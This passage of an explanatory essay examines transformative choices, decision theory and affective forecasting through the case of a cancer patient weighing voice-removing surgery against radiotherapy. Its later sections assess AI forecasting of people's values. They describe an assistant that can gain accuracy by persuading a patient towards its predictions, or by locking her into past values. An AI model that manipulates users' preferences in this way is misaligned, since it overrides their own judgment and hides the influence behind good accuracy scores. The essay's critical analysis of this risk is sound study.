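4. If she doesn't know what it will be like, she can't rationally judge its subjective value.
5. She therefore can't work out which option has the highest expected value.

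Paul accepts that ordinary people can choose rationally with vague values and some mistaken beliefs. But she argues that someone who has never had a child has no basis for even a rough estimate of the value of having one. This applies equally to people who decide against having children because they think they would dislike being parents.

The person also cannot rely only on the values she already knows. She might want a child to pass on her genes, but her experience of parenthood could be good or bad enough to outweigh that reason.

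Personal transformation adds a separate difficulty. Even if someone could learn how they would value the outcome afterwards, they would have to decide whether to use those values or their current ones. The expected utility formula takes one set of utilities and doesn't specify whether they should reflect the person's current or future values.

### Our patient before and after surgery

Suppose our patient's v is 0.5 today, and living without her voice would raise it to 0.8. The chances of survival are still 0.6 with surgery and 0.4 with radiotherapy.

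| Values used | Surgery | Radiotherapy | Better treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those she has now (v = 0.5) | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.40 | Radiotherapy |
| Those she would have after surgery (v = 0.8) | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.40 | Surgery |

If she has radiotherapy and survives, her v will presumably stay near 0.5 and she will think she chose well. She will also think so if she has surgery and survives, so her satisfaction afterwards can't show which treatment she should have chosen.

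### Learning from people who have been through it

In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) reject the fourth step. They distinguish between knowing what an experience is like and knowing how good or bad it is. Few people know what torture is like, but anyone can rationally refuse to undergo it for a couple of dollars.

They also imagine a funfair with a free attraction called the Mystery Closet, which gives visitors an experience they have almost certainly never had. All of the thousands of people who have tried it valued it greatly. Mary can't know what the experience will be like, but she has excellent evidence that she will like it. If half of the people who try durian quite like it and half feel slightly sick, she can give each reaction a probability of 0.5 and decide whether to try it based on how she feels about risk.

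Besides testimony, Dougherty and colleagues suggest watching what other people do and drawing on similar experiences. A patient who once lost her voice for a week with laryngitis knows a little about being unable to speak. Sharadin (2015), in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, likewise argues that a person can form reasonable expectations about an experience, because what it is like depends on facts she can find out about it and on what she herself is like. However, she also needs to know how those facts combine to produce the feeling, and Mary's case suggests that the facts alone may not tell her.

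Dougherty and colleagues add that Paul's argument would rule out far too many rational choices. Suppose somebody asks Mary on a date. There is a small chance that saying yes will eventually lead to parenthood, so on Paul's argument she would need a value for parenthood to decide whether to accept. Almost any decision carries some chance of a new experience, and we don't usually think that this makes rational choice impossible.

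The reply is convincing when everyone gives the same report, as with torture or the closet. Former patients disagree more. If 70 per cent of them put v at 0.8 and the rest put it at 0.3, the average is 0.65, which gives surgery an expected utility of 0.39 and makes radiotherapy very slightly better. Among teachers the split might be 60 to 40, for an average of 0.60. Among people who live with a partner it might be 80 to 20, for an average of 0.70, which favours surgery. Our patient is a teacher who lives with her partner, and the hospital may have treated only a few people like that.

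Testimony has another weakness when an experience changes people's values. *Digital Life Models and Transformative Choices* (Register, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of joining a cult. Its members may sincerely report that they are happy, and a newcomer may have good reason to expect that she would be happy too. But if she finds the cult's values repellent, the members' happiness is a poor reason to join. The former patients who report a v of 0.8 are also judging by values that our patient doesn't yet have.

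According to Villiger's overview, Paul accepts that testimony can sometimes make a choice rational, but she thinks relying on it usually makes the choice less authentic, because she holds that authenticity requires a person to imagine the outcome from her own point of view. Critics respond that people can imagine parenthood well enough from related experiences. One meta-analysis found that people were no worse at forecasting their feelings about transformative outcomes than about familiar ones.

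### Treating the unknown value as a risk

Some philosophers, including Yoaav Isaacs, see transformative choices as just very uncertain ones, which decision theory is designed to handle. Our patient can assign probabilities to her later v, as she does to her survival. If she thinks v is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8, its average is 0.6 and surgery scores 0.36. Under expected utility theory only the average matters here, so she could be very unsure about v and still have a clear answer.

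But she needs some basis for the probabilities. If she takes them from former patients, she faces the same disagreement between groups. If she makes them up, the calculation makes her guesses look more precise than they are. She may also overlook some of the ways she could react. Decision theorists call the discovery of such possibilities awareness growth, and Villiger notes in an overview that some theorists treat Paul's puzzle as a case of it.

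Some defenders of standard decision theory reply that it never required people to consult their utilities. On their view, preferences come before utilities, and a decision to become a parent is rational if it is consistent with the person's other preferences. This view protects the theory from Paul's objection, but it doesn't help a patient who is trying to work out which treatment she prefers.

### Does it matter what the outcome is like?

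In *Transformative Decisions*, Reuter and Messerli (2018) challenge the second step, which gives subjective value such a large role. They describe a woman deciding whether to have a child who bases 40 per cent of her decision on what her partner wants, 35 per cent on money and 25 per cent on what having a baby would be like. Her partner very much wants a child, and her finances favour neither option. Having a child therefore scores at least 0.4 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5, or 0.575. Even if the unknown experience counts entirely in favour of remaining childless, that option scores at most 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1, or 0.425, so she can rank the two without knowing what parenthood is like.

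In Reuter and Messerli's surveys, people often gave little weight to what an outcome would be like when making such decisions. Similarly, a cancer patient who wants above all to see her children grow up might choose surgery that will take her voice without knowing what it is like to live without one.

The arithmetic works because the woman caps the influence of the unknown experience at 25 per cent. Paul argues that nobody can justify such a cap in advance, because the experience might be so much better or worse than she allowed that it swamps the other criteria. Villiger (2023) sides with Paul in *Rational transformative decision-making*. The criteria may also affect one another, for example if having a child changes how much money matters to her. Reuter and Messerli's argument is strongest for people whose other reasons are very firm, which isn't true of our patient, who is torn over her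 voice.

### Choosing in order to find out

Paul proposes that a person who can't know whether she will enjoy parenthood ask instead whether she wants to discover what it is like, good or bad. Paul calls the value of this discovery "revelatory value."

The proposal has found little support. Villiger's overview reports three main criticisms. First, if the unknown subjective value can swamp other considerations, it should be able to swamp the wish for discovery too. Second, it is unclear what kind of value discovery has. If its value comes from how the discovery feels, the person can't know it in advance either. If it doesn't, Paul has to explain why it is enough to settle the choice when other values that don't depend on feelings are not. Third, the proposal doesn't help someone choose between two experiences that would both be revealing.

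Discovery also seems a strange reason for a cancer patient to choose an operation. It fits a free choice, such as moving abroad, better than a choice between two treatments she never wanted to need. When Reuter and Messerli asked people about several transformative choices, discovery was their main reason only for the imaginary choice of becoming a vampire.

### Giving weight to past, present and future selves

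Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) addresses the change in values directly. Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like the members of a group and gives each a weight in the decision. If our patient gives her later self a weight of w and her present self the rest, the value she should use is

v = (1 − w) × 0.5 + w × 0.8

With equal weights, v is 0.65 and surgery scores 0.39, so radiotherapy is slightly better. Surgery becomes better when w is more than 5/9, or about 0.56. For example, with a weight of 0.6 on her later self and 0.4 on her present one, v is 0.68 and surgery is better, with a score of 0.408. Past selves can also change the result. Perhaps she trained as a singer when she was young and would then have put v at only 0.2. If she moves a weight of 0.1 from her present self to that younger one, v falls to 0.65 and radiotherapy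 is better again.

This method makes the disagreement explicit, but someone has to choose the weights. With all the weight on future selves, the method would recommend joining any cult that reliably produces contented members, while putting it all on the present self would mean ignoring how the patient will feel for the rest of her life. Register and colleagues cite a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals wants to give away his wealth but expects to become conservative with age. Many people would hesitate to let the older man's views count fully, even if he will hold them for much longer.

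### Comparing utilities between people, and between selves

Averaging the values of two selves also requires measuring them on a common scale. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares choosing for a future self to dividing resources between different people, because both involve weighing values across minds that have no access to each other. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility.

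The problem arises because each person's utilities have meaning only on her own scale. We can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit because water freezes and boils at known points on both scales. To convert one person's utilities into another's, we would similarly need two outcomes whose utilities we could match across the two people, but nobody has found a way to identify such outcomes.

Setting death at 0 and life with a voice at 1 is harmless when we look at one person at one time, but it can mislead us when we compare our patient before and after surgery. Suppose we could measure both selves on a single scale where death is always 0.

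| | Life with her voice | Life without it | v as a doctor would measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After surgery, if life without her voice has become better for her | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| After surgery, if she only misses her voice less | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

A standard gamble or time trade-off would give 0.8 in both of the later cases, because it measures only how life without her voice compares with life with it. In the first case, her life is better than she expected. In the second, it is exactly as good as she expected, but she now thinks less of what she lost (0.5/0.625 is also 0.8). On the single scale, surgery is worth 0.48 in the first case, above the 0.40 for radiotherapy, and 0.30 in the second, below it. No question about her preferences after the operation could show which had happened.

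### Villiger's argument about AI

Villiger argues that an AI system could not make a transformative choice rational, even though it could read far more testimony than any patient and match it to her in much more detail. He assumes that the system is unbiased, draws the right conclusions from whatever relevant data exist and lets its users judge roughly how accurate it is. His objections therefore concern what the data could ever contain.

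He begins by contrasting values with probabilities. A system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend learns from records of who did, and it outputs a number between 0 and 1 with a plain meaning. To predict how much value someone will get from parenthood, a system would need records of how much other parents got. Those records would be utilities, each on that parent's own scale, and the system could not convert them to the asker's scale without two anchor points.

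Parents could instead rate parenthood on a seven-step scale from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked". Villiger accepts that such ratings are easier to collect and interpret, but notes that the steps may not be evenly spaced and that people may understand the labels differently. Liking an outcome is also only part of valuing it. A father might find the early years miserable and still consider them the most worthwhile of his life.

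Another approach is to skip values and predict preferences from what people choose, as a streaming service does with films. Villiger thinks this is pointless for transformative choices. If nobody can know beforehand which option is best for them, their choices reveal only their guesses about which is best. If a program found that most patients like ours refuse surgery, that pattern would reflect what those patients expected, and their expectations might be wrong in the same way as hers.

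The objection about anchor points is weaker against a forecast of v. Former patients all answer using the same two end points, death and life with a voice, so a program could learn from their answers the v our patient would probably report after surgery. This doesn't require knowing whether one patient's 0.8 means as much happiness as another's. She would need anchor points to weigh her later values against her present ones, because v alone can't show whether her life has improved or she has merely come to miss her voice less.

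### Whose values does a personalised prediction use?

A program could also draw on data about the patient herself. In 2024, Earp and colleagues proposed one that would use an incapacitated patient's emails and posts to predict which treatment she would want. If such a program worked, it might seem that anyone could use it to learn how they would value a transformative outcome by their own standards.

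Villiger denies this. Suppose a program has data on how often a woman watches baby videos and what she has written about parenthood in her diary. The program can't predict anything from these data without a generalisation, such as "the more someone watches baby videos, the more they will value parenthood", which comes from other people who became parents. The woman's data only narrow her reference class, the group of similar people the prediction is based on.

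Some generalisations come from one person's own history. If she has always chosen vanilla ice cream over strawberry, a program can predict that she will do so again. But she has never made a choice like having a first child. The program might instead find that she has usually got more value from options she wrote about warmly, and apply that pattern to parenthood. Villiger replies that if the person can't know what parenthood will be worth to her, there is little reason to expect her warm words about it to be a good guide to its value.

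He concludes that an AI must base its prediction either on other people's values about parenthood or on her own values about other things. If these lead to different predictions, she has no obvious way to decide between them.

### Is an accurate forecast enough?

One could answer that a forecast's source doesn't matter if the forecast is right. The 0.6 chance of surviving surgery also comes from data on other patients, and nobody rejects it for that reason. If a program had correctly forecast the later v of many patients, our patient would have good reason to believe its forecast of 0.8, even if the program couldn't explain why she would feel that way.

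Villiger replies to this objection by granting, for the sake of argument, that the forecasts are accurate, even about how a person's values will shift. He argues that the person would still be a stranger to the parent she might become. If she talked to a digital twin of herself that had been put through simulated parenthood, she would be talking to an imitation of her later self that has never had a child. Villiger sees no reason why this should help her more than talking to a real parent who used to be like her.

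Register and colleagues are more hopeful. They propose "digital life models", which would simulate one person's mind in her circumstances and run it through many possible futures. She would receive a few typical life paths with rough probabilities, each told from the point of view of her future self. She could then ask whether she recognises that self as a development of who she is now, as she might if she had taken on the values of a parent but not those of a cult member. Nobody has built such a model, and Register and colleagues accept that it may not be feasible. They cite the study in which interview-based agents reproduced people's survey answers, but it did not test whether the agents could predict how people's values change after a major event.

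Villiger's last and strongest argument is that no forecast can determine how much weight our patient should give her present and future values, because that is a question about what she ought to do. But this argument doesn't apply to every transformative choice. If her v were 0.7 now and 0.8 after surgery, surgery would score 0.42 by her present values and 0.48 by her later ones, against 0.40 for radiotherapy. Surgery would be better by both sets of values, so an accurate forecast would be enough for her to choose it, without weights or a common scale. If her v were 0.5 now and 0.8 later, her present values would favour radiotherapy and her later ones surgery, and even a perfect forecast would leave her to decide which values to follow.

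She would also need evidence that the forecast is accurate for someone like her. Researchers can check forecasts of life after surgery only against people who had the operation, and many of them may have been less troubled by the prospect of losing their voice. A program could forecast accurately for those patients and still be wrong about a woman who is inclined to refuse.

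## How well are later feelings and changed values forecast in practice?

Even if Paul is right that nobody can fully know the value of a transformative experience in advance, people often forecast their later feelings, and psychologists can check those forecasts. Research on this kind of prediction, called affective forecasting, grew quickly after Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and their colleagues published a set of experiments in 1998. They found that people usually expect events to affect them more than they do, an error known as the impact bias. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) mentions studies of people who split up with a partner, failed to get tenure or saw their football team lose.

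### A newspaper story about a child's death

In one of the 1998 experiments, some people read a summary of a newspaper article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole article. Others read the article, answered questions about how well written and absorbing it was, and then rated their feelings. The forecasters predicted worse feelings than the readers reported.

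In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) ran a similar experiment but questioned three groups of readers at different times.

| Group | Number of people | Average rating of how bad they felt (9-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters, who read only the summary | 94 | 4.92 |
| Readers asked immediately | 93 | 4.33 |
| Readers asked after questions about the writing | 92 | 3.41 |
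| Readers asked after a neutral two-minute video | 86 | 2.93 |

The difference between the forecasters and the readers asked immediately was small enough to be chance, but the other two differences were not. The forecasters were therefore roughly right about the first moments and too gloomy about how they would feel two minutes later. Because the forecasters and the readers were different people, the experiment measures only the average error, not whether someone who predicted an unusually strong reaction would have had one.

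### How large are the errors?

Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that the usual procedure makes people look worse at forecasting their feelings than they are. Researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how they will feel "in general" some time after it. At that later time, they ask people how they feel in general, without mentioning the event. If people thought the first question was about their feelings towards the event, they predicted those feelings but later reported how they felt overall.

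To test this, the team asked students three weeks before the 2008 American presidential election how happy they would be a few days after a win by Barack Obama. Half predicted their happiness in general and half their happiness about the result, and the two groups gave nearly the same answers. After Obama won, the team asked half the students to rate their general happiness and half their happiness about the result. Supporters of his opponent, John McCain, were much happier in general than they had predicted, by 1.44 standard deviations, but those who rated their happiness about the result were almost exactly as unhappy as predicted.

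Across all supporters, forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with later feelings about the result but only 0.30 with later feelings in general. They accounted for about 79 per cent of the variation between people in the first case and 9 per cent in the second. The first figure is less impressive than it looks because Obama's supporters were pleased and McCain's were not, so a forecaster who knew only which candidate each student preferred would also have done well.

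At least three quarters of another group of students said they had understood the general question to be about the election result. In a third study, adding two questions that clarified the meaning made predictions about an exam less extreme. On a nine-point scale, expected happiness rose from 4.33 to 5.14 for a disappointing grade and fell from 8.44 to 7.38 for a surprisingly good one.

Levine and colleagues also combined 84 earlier studies with a total of 9,870 participants. On average, people overestimated their feelings by 0.55 standard deviations. The error was 0.80 when researchers asked about feelings in general after a delay, and about zero when they asked about the event immediately after it happened.

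Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied that Levine and colleagues had left out studies that contradicted their claim, misclassified others and merged conditions designed to have opposite effects. With these corrections, the error rose from about zero to 0.50, or to 0.35 without the most disputed studies. Levine and colleagues rejected some of the recoding. For example, in recoding one article, Wilson and Gilbert had assumed that everyone who bought an object was unhappy with the price, although some buyers were pleased. Levine and colleagues also maintained that the main pattern survived the corrections, since errors were still largest in forecasts of general feelings after a delay.

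The two sides agree that people overestimate how much an event will change their general mood. For our patient, this is probably the more important kind of forecast, because her v should reflect her whole life after surgery, including the hours when her voice doesn't matter, such as when she is reading or asleep. But she would be reminded of her loss whenever she tried to speak, which is far more often than most people think about an election.

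Forecasts about ordinary life contain smaller errors. For *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (2026), Moeck, Grewal and colleagues asked 209 people in Australia each evening how they would feel the next day, and then asked them nine times a day how they felt. People overestimated their negative feelings by about 6 points out of 100 when forecasting the next day, but by 16 points when forecasting the coming week.

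The daily forecasts were usually right about whether a day would be better or worse than normal, but they exaggerated the difference. When people predicted 10 points more negative feeling than was usual for them, they felt only about 2.5 points more. More than half of the variation in daily ratings came from lasting differences between people, so a program that always predicted each person's usual mood would be a strong baseline. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* (2024) notes that other studies have found accurate forecasts and even underestimates, and calls the usual conclusion that people overestimate the intensity of their feelings too simple.

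### Adapting to illness

If people overestimate how long a bad event will affect them, healthy people should expect serious illness to make them unhappier than it does. Jason Riis and colleagues tested this in 2005 with patients on haemodialysis, who regularly need a machine to clean their blood. The patients and a matched group of healthy people rated their mood several times a day for a week. The researchers found no evidence that the patients were less happy than the healthy group. Healthy people who imagined being on dialysis expected worse moods than the patients reported.

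This evidence is striking because the patients rated their feelings at the time and didn't have to remember or sum up their lives. But the study did not follow the same people from health into illness, and finding no difference in a modest sample doesn't prove there was none. Levine and colleagues report an overall error of only 0.15 standard deviations for the study, although that figure may combine several comparisons.

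People also adapt to some conditions less than others. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* lists mental illness and chronic pain as the problems whose importance people are most likely to underestimate, because both are hard to adapt to and hard for others to imagine. An operation that ended our patient's natural speech and left her in constant pain might be worse than she expected, even if she adapted well to losing her voice.

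### Has the feeling changed, or the scale?

People who are ill may also rate their lives highly because they have changed how they use the scale, which researchers call scale recalibration. Suppose our patient rates her life 8 out of 10 before surgery and 8 again a year later. She may have adapted fully. Or a 10 may once have meant a day of teaching followed by an evening of singing, and now mean a day when she swallows without trouble. In that case, her life has got worse even though her rating is the same.

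Asking about her mood at the time wouldn't settle this, since she would still have to choose a number for each moment. A partial remedy, the then-test, asks her after surgery to rate her earlier life again by her present standards. If she now gives it a 10, her life has fallen two points on the new scale. But she may remember her old life as better than it was, and the test can't distinguish that mistake from a change of scale.

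Researchers can also ask questions that depend less on personal standards, such as how often she turned down an invitation last month or how many nights she slept badly. These answers are easier to compare over time, but they describe how she lives, not how much she minds. The time trade-off also avoids numbered ratings, but her v would rise whether her new life had improved or she had merely come to miss her voice less.

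Two measures of people's feelings over the same week can differ widely. In the study by Moeck and colleagues, people rated their negative feelings at 24 out of 100 on average during the week, but at 32 when they looked back at the end of it. A forecast of 32 would have matched the later rating exactly but missed the earlier average by 8 points. Anyone who trains a program to forecast feelings has to choose between such measures, and the program will learn any errors in the chosen one.

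### Asking someone who has been there

Since imagination is unreliable, Gilbert proposed relying on the reports of people who have already had the experience. Gilbert, Wilson, Matthew Killingsworth and Rebecca Eyre tested this in 2009 with speed dates. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, 33 female students each spent five minutes with one of eight male students. Before the date, some of the women saw the man's photograph and a profile with details such as his home town and favourite film. The others saw only another woman's rating, from 1 to 100, of how much she had enjoyed a date with him, Time explains.

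Each woman predicted how much she would enjoy the date, then saw the information she had not yet been given and met the man. The women who predicted from a stranger's rating alone made errors about half as large as those who predicted from the photograph and profile. The published analysis covers 25 women, presumably because the first woman to meet each of the eight men supplied a rating and made no such forecast.

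In a second experiment, 88 students wrote a story and learned that it would be used to assign them one of three personality types. Half read full descriptions of the types and predicted how they would feel about each. The other half learned only how one earlier student had felt after receiving the least flattering type. The researchers then gave everyone that type. Forecasts based on the earlier student's reaction had errors 63 per cent smaller than those based on the descriptions.

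Most people didn't believe this method worked. Three quarters of the women thought the photograph and profile would have given a better forecast of the date they had just been on, and 84 per cent would have preferred them for a future date. A report to the National Science Foundation, which funded later work, adds that people expected friends' reports to be more useful than strangers', but both were equally useful. The same project found that Koreans also underused other people's reports.

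These experiments are the best evidence that other people's experience can help predict someone's feelings. However, the people who based their forecasts on a stranger's reaction still knew about that reaction when they had the experience themselves. Hearing that the last date went well may have led a woman to enjoy hers more, which would have made the forecast look better than it was.

Gilbert's team also specified when the method should fail. In passages quoted by Bownds (2009) in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, they explain that a stranger's report is better than imagination if people differ little and imagine badly, and worse if they differ a lot and imagine well.

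In the earlier example, 70 per cent of former patients put v at 0.8 and the rest put it at 0.3. Suppose that our patient would turn out like a randomly chosen member of this group, and that she currently imagines a v of 0.5. Her own forecast would be off by 0.27 on average (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2). Using one randomly chosen former patient's answer would reduce the average error to 0.21, because she and that patient would differ by 0.5 in 42 per cent of cases. If she had imagined 0.7, her average error would be 0.19, and her own forecast would be better than a single former patient's answer. With many reports, she could predict the most common answer, 0.8, and be off by only 0.15 on average.

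Other people's reports should be less useful for predicting life after losing a larynx than for predicting a speed date. The students were of similar age and background, and five minutes of conversation was unlikely to change what any of them cared about. Their reports also came from people who had just had the experience, whereas a former patient may have adapted over ten years, and patients who died can't report at all. Enjoyment was most of what mattered about the date, but our patient also cares about her work and her family. However, she may imagine life after surgery much less accurately than the students imagined a date, in which case even a rather unrepresentative report could improve her forecast.

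### Predicting lives from data

A program could combine thousands of such reports with facts about the person asking. The best-known test of how well this approach can work is the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and many colleagues published in 2020. They gave 160 research teams thousands of facts about each of more than 4,000 American families, collected between a child's birth and age nine. The teams tried to predict how the families were doing when the child was 15.

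The organisers scored the predictions on families they had held back, using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average. The best entries reached about 0.2 for material hardship and school grades, and about 0.05 for four other outcomes, including eviction and the child's perseverance. A simple statistical model that used only four facts about each family did almost as well.

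Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why their lives had been so hard to predict. In 2024, they reported that some of the error came from things the data didn't contain, such as events after the child turned nine or circumstances the survey had never asked about. The rest came from having too few families for an algorithm to learn complicated patterns. More powerful models can reduce the second kind of error but not the first. A patient's later feelings about surgery could likewise depend on whether a complication develops or her partner leaves, and neither is in her records on the day she decides.

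The Challenge predates current language models and concerned circumstances more than feelings, but work on well-being has had similar results. Ekaterina Oparina and colleagues (2025) used machine learning to predict well-being in surveys of over a million people in Germany, Britain and the United States. Machine learning did better than ordinary regression, but only slightly in absolute terms. Adding many more facts about each person helped more, roughly doubling the predictive power of both methods. Both methods predicted how people felt when they answered the survey, which should be easier than predicting how they will feel after their lives have changed.

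### Predicting how patients feel after treatment

The forecasts closest to the one our patient needs come from medicine. Hospitals often give patients questionnaires about pain, movement, mood or quality of life before and after treatment, and researchers train programs to predict the later answers. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* (2024), a review by researchers at the University of Florida, found 68 such studies published since 2019. About half concerned surgery on joints and limbs, but a few concerned cancer, and one predicted answers to a questionnaire about difficulty swallowing.

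Many of the studies predicted a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient's pain would improve by enough to matter. Researchers usually score such predictions by the area under the curve, or AUROC. If you pick at random one patient who improved and one who didn't, the AUROC is the probability that the program gave the first a higher chance of improving, so guessing scores 0.5. The best scores in each study ranged from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.94, with a median of 0.77.

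A score of 0.77 means that the program would rank the two patients wrongly almost a quarter of the time. If half the patients improve and the program's scores follow a bell-shaped curve in each group, that score corresponds to explaining about a fifth of the variation between patients, which is close to the best results in the Fragile Families Challenge. Actual performance may be lower, because the median covers only each study's best result and just one of the 68 studies tested its model on outside data. Several studies found no useful relationship between the information available beforehand and what patients later reported.

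The best predictor was usually the patient's score before treatment. Part of the reason may be arithmetic. Someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can't improve by 10 points. Someone who filled in the first form on an unusually bad day will probably improve regardless of the surgery. A program that has learned only these patterns can predict improvement fairly well without any information about what the patient values. A fair test would therefore compare each program with a simple rule based on the earlier score alone.

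The review suggests that if we can predict how a patient would rate her life after a treatment, we can know whether she would prefer to have it. This doesn't follow if the treatment changes her values, as in the earlier example of conflicting present and later values. Most of the questionnaires also measure symptoms, such as knee pain, and daily activities, which can improve without any change in what a patient wants from her life.

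### Talking to a simulated future self

Many people would rather sample a transformative experience than rely on others' reports. In *Evaluating Transformative Decisions*, Chituc, Paul and Crockett (2021) asked 100 childless adults to imagine they could spend 24 hours in a possible future as the parent of their own child. Seventy-six per cent said they would go. Of these, 91 per cent would pay, and the median price was $150. Interest was highest, at 96 per cent, among people who leaned towards having children but were unsure.

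Chituc and colleagues also offer a different explanation for Reuter and Messerli's finding that people often place little weight on what parenthood would be like. They suggest that people give less weight to things they find hard to judge, just as someone who knows nothing about diamonds may choose by size and ignore clarity. If so, our patient might very much want to know what life without her voice is like, and still leave it out of her decision because she can't find out.

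Language models can now imitate such a visit. Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) built *Future You*, a system in which young adults describe their lives and hopes and then chat with an AI character that plays them at age 60. In an experiment with 344 participants, users reported less anxiety and a stronger sense of connection to their future selves after a short conversation. The conversation could have these benefits even if everything the character said about the future were wrong.

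Nothing in such a system ensures that the simulated future self resembles the person the user will become. The model writes this character from the user's account and what it has learned about people in general, so it may repeat the user's mistaken expectations in a more persuasive form. Digital twins of people as they are now capture little of what distinguishes one person from another, and simulating a future self also requires predicting decades of change.

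Researchers could test the idea with data from a long-running survey. They could give a model the answers that participants gave at 30, have it answer as those people at 60, and compare its answers with the ones they actually gave. The test should include a simple baseline that predicts each person will give the same answers at 60 as at 30.

### Forecasting a change of values

The studies above forecast moods, enjoyment, symptoms, satisfaction or events, but none forecast how an individual's values would change. Even the dialysis study measured how patients felt, and people can recover their usual mood without changing what they care about. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes experiments with psychedelic drugs that recorded lasting personal changes but did not predict them. The same entry suggests that researchers may need to follow people over time to capture such changes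 because they are lasting.

For laryngeal cancer, such a study would begin before patients chose a treatment. Researchers would measure each patient's v several times over a week or two and estimate how much weight she gave to speech, swallowing, work and length of life. They would record forecasts of these values after treatment from the patient, a former patient similar to her and a program. They would ask the same questions again one year and three years after treatment. Patients who had radiotherapy would show how much values change after cancer even when people keep their voices.

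The score should reward forecasts of how much each individual changes. One suitable measure is

Skill = 1 − Σ(actual change − forecast change)² / Σ(actual change − average change)²

Suppose that v rises by 0.3 for two patients and stays the same for a third, so the average rise is 0.2. A program that predicts a rise of 0.2 for everyone scores 0, even though it gets the group's average exactly right. One that predicts rises of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 scores about 0.67 (1 − 0.02/0.06). In a real test, the baseline average would have to come from earlier patients, because nobody could know the new group's average in advance.

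Inconsistent answers would limit the score of even a perfect program. If each measurement of v has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and patients' true changes have a standard deviation of 0.15, almost half of the variation in measured change is noise, and the highest expected score is about 0.53. Averaging four independent measurements before treatment and four afterwards would raise that limit to about 0.82.

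Researchers could not randomly assign patients to lose their voices, so those who chose surgery would differ from those who refused it. To learn more about reluctant patients, researchers could include people whose tumours leave surgery as the only reasonable option. Some of these patients would dread losing their voices as much as those who refuse surgery do, and researchers could check whether the program forecast their later values as accurately as other patients'.

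## Does predicting people's preferences change them?

A forecast of a patient's later values may change those values if she sees it. Suppose our patient reads a program's forecast that a year after surgery she would put v at 0.8. She may begin to picture that life more favourably, choose the operation and later report a v of 0.8. The forecast will look accurate, but it may have helped to cause her answer.

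The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin points out that a system that predicts preferences can become more accurate either by learning what a person prefers or by moving her preferences towards its predictions. Its accuracy score doesn't show which has happened.

### Learning and persuading can earn the same score

Suppose our patient's v is 0.5 in the first week, but a program estimates it at 0.8 and wrongly predicts that she will choose surgery. A program that learns might ask her more questions and lower its estimate to 0.6. A program that persuades might keep its estimate and show her videos of cheerful former patients until her v rises to 0.7.

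| | Her v, week 1 | Estimate, week 1 | Her v, week 2 | Estimate, week 2 | Error, week 2 | Predicted and actual choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that learns | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | Radiotherapy |
| Program that persuades | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | Surgery |

Both programs reduce their error from 0.3 to 0.1 and now predict her choice correctly. But the persuaded patient has an operation that is worth 0.30 by her first-week values, while radiotherapy is worth 0.40 by those same values. By her new values the operation is worth 0.42, so she won't complain.

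A mathematical model from Google DeepMind shows why the two are so hard to tell apart. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, describe a person with values V and an assistant with an estimate M of those values. If we leave out everything else that influences the person, each step changes the two as follows:

new M = M + λ(V − M)

new V = V + α(M − V)

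Here λ is how fast the assistant learns and α is how strongly it pulls the person towards its estimate. Subtracting one line from the other gives

new gap = (1 − λ − α) × old gap

The gap therefore depends only on the sum of λ and α. In the table, the program that learns has a λ of 2/3 and an α of 0, and the program that persuades has a λ of 0 and an α of 2/3.

A program can come to persuade people without anyone intending it. If developers keep retraining it on the responses of people who have seen its output, and keep the versions with the fewest errors, they may select versions that make people more predictable. Tomašev and colleagues cite earlier work by Krueger and colleagues on hidden incentives of this kind. A program can't gain accuracy this way if it was trained only once, on old records, and nobody sees its predictions.

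Researchers could test this by having a program predict every patient's choice from the same kind of data, but showing the predictions to only a random half of the patients. If the program was clearly more accurate for that half, the extra accuracy would have to come from influence. The other half would also show how much people change without the program's influence. Judgments can drift. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) found that when scientists rated the same research idea again, their ratings moved by 0.61 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

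### An assistant that holds people to their past

Tomašev and colleagues worry most about an assistant that keeps people's values from changing. The assistant estimates a person's values from her past, so if it influences her at all, it pushes her toward the values she used to hold. They call this value lock-in.

In their model, certain values suit a person's circumstances best, and she gradually adapts towards them at a rate w. Suppose that her circumstances keep changing, so that the most suitable values move by d at every step. If friends and chance have no effect, the equations imply that she will settle into trailing behind by

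lag = (d / w) × (1 + α/λ)

With d = 0.01 and w = 0.1, she would trail by 0.1 without an assistant. An assistant with α = 0.2 and λ = 0.1 would triple that lag to 0.3. Faster learning reduces the harm because the estimate is less out of date.

The model also assumes that people use an assistant more when its estimate is close to their current values, whether or not those values still suit them. Tomašev and colleagues call the result a trust trap. For example, a newly retired man whose assistant still plans his days around achievement and status may like its suggestions and keep using it, even though he would be happier with a different kind of life.

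These results describe a mathematical model, and the values of α and λ above are invented. The model also treats fitting one's circumstances as a benefit, although Tomašev and colleagues accept that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary.

### Which preferences should judge the change?

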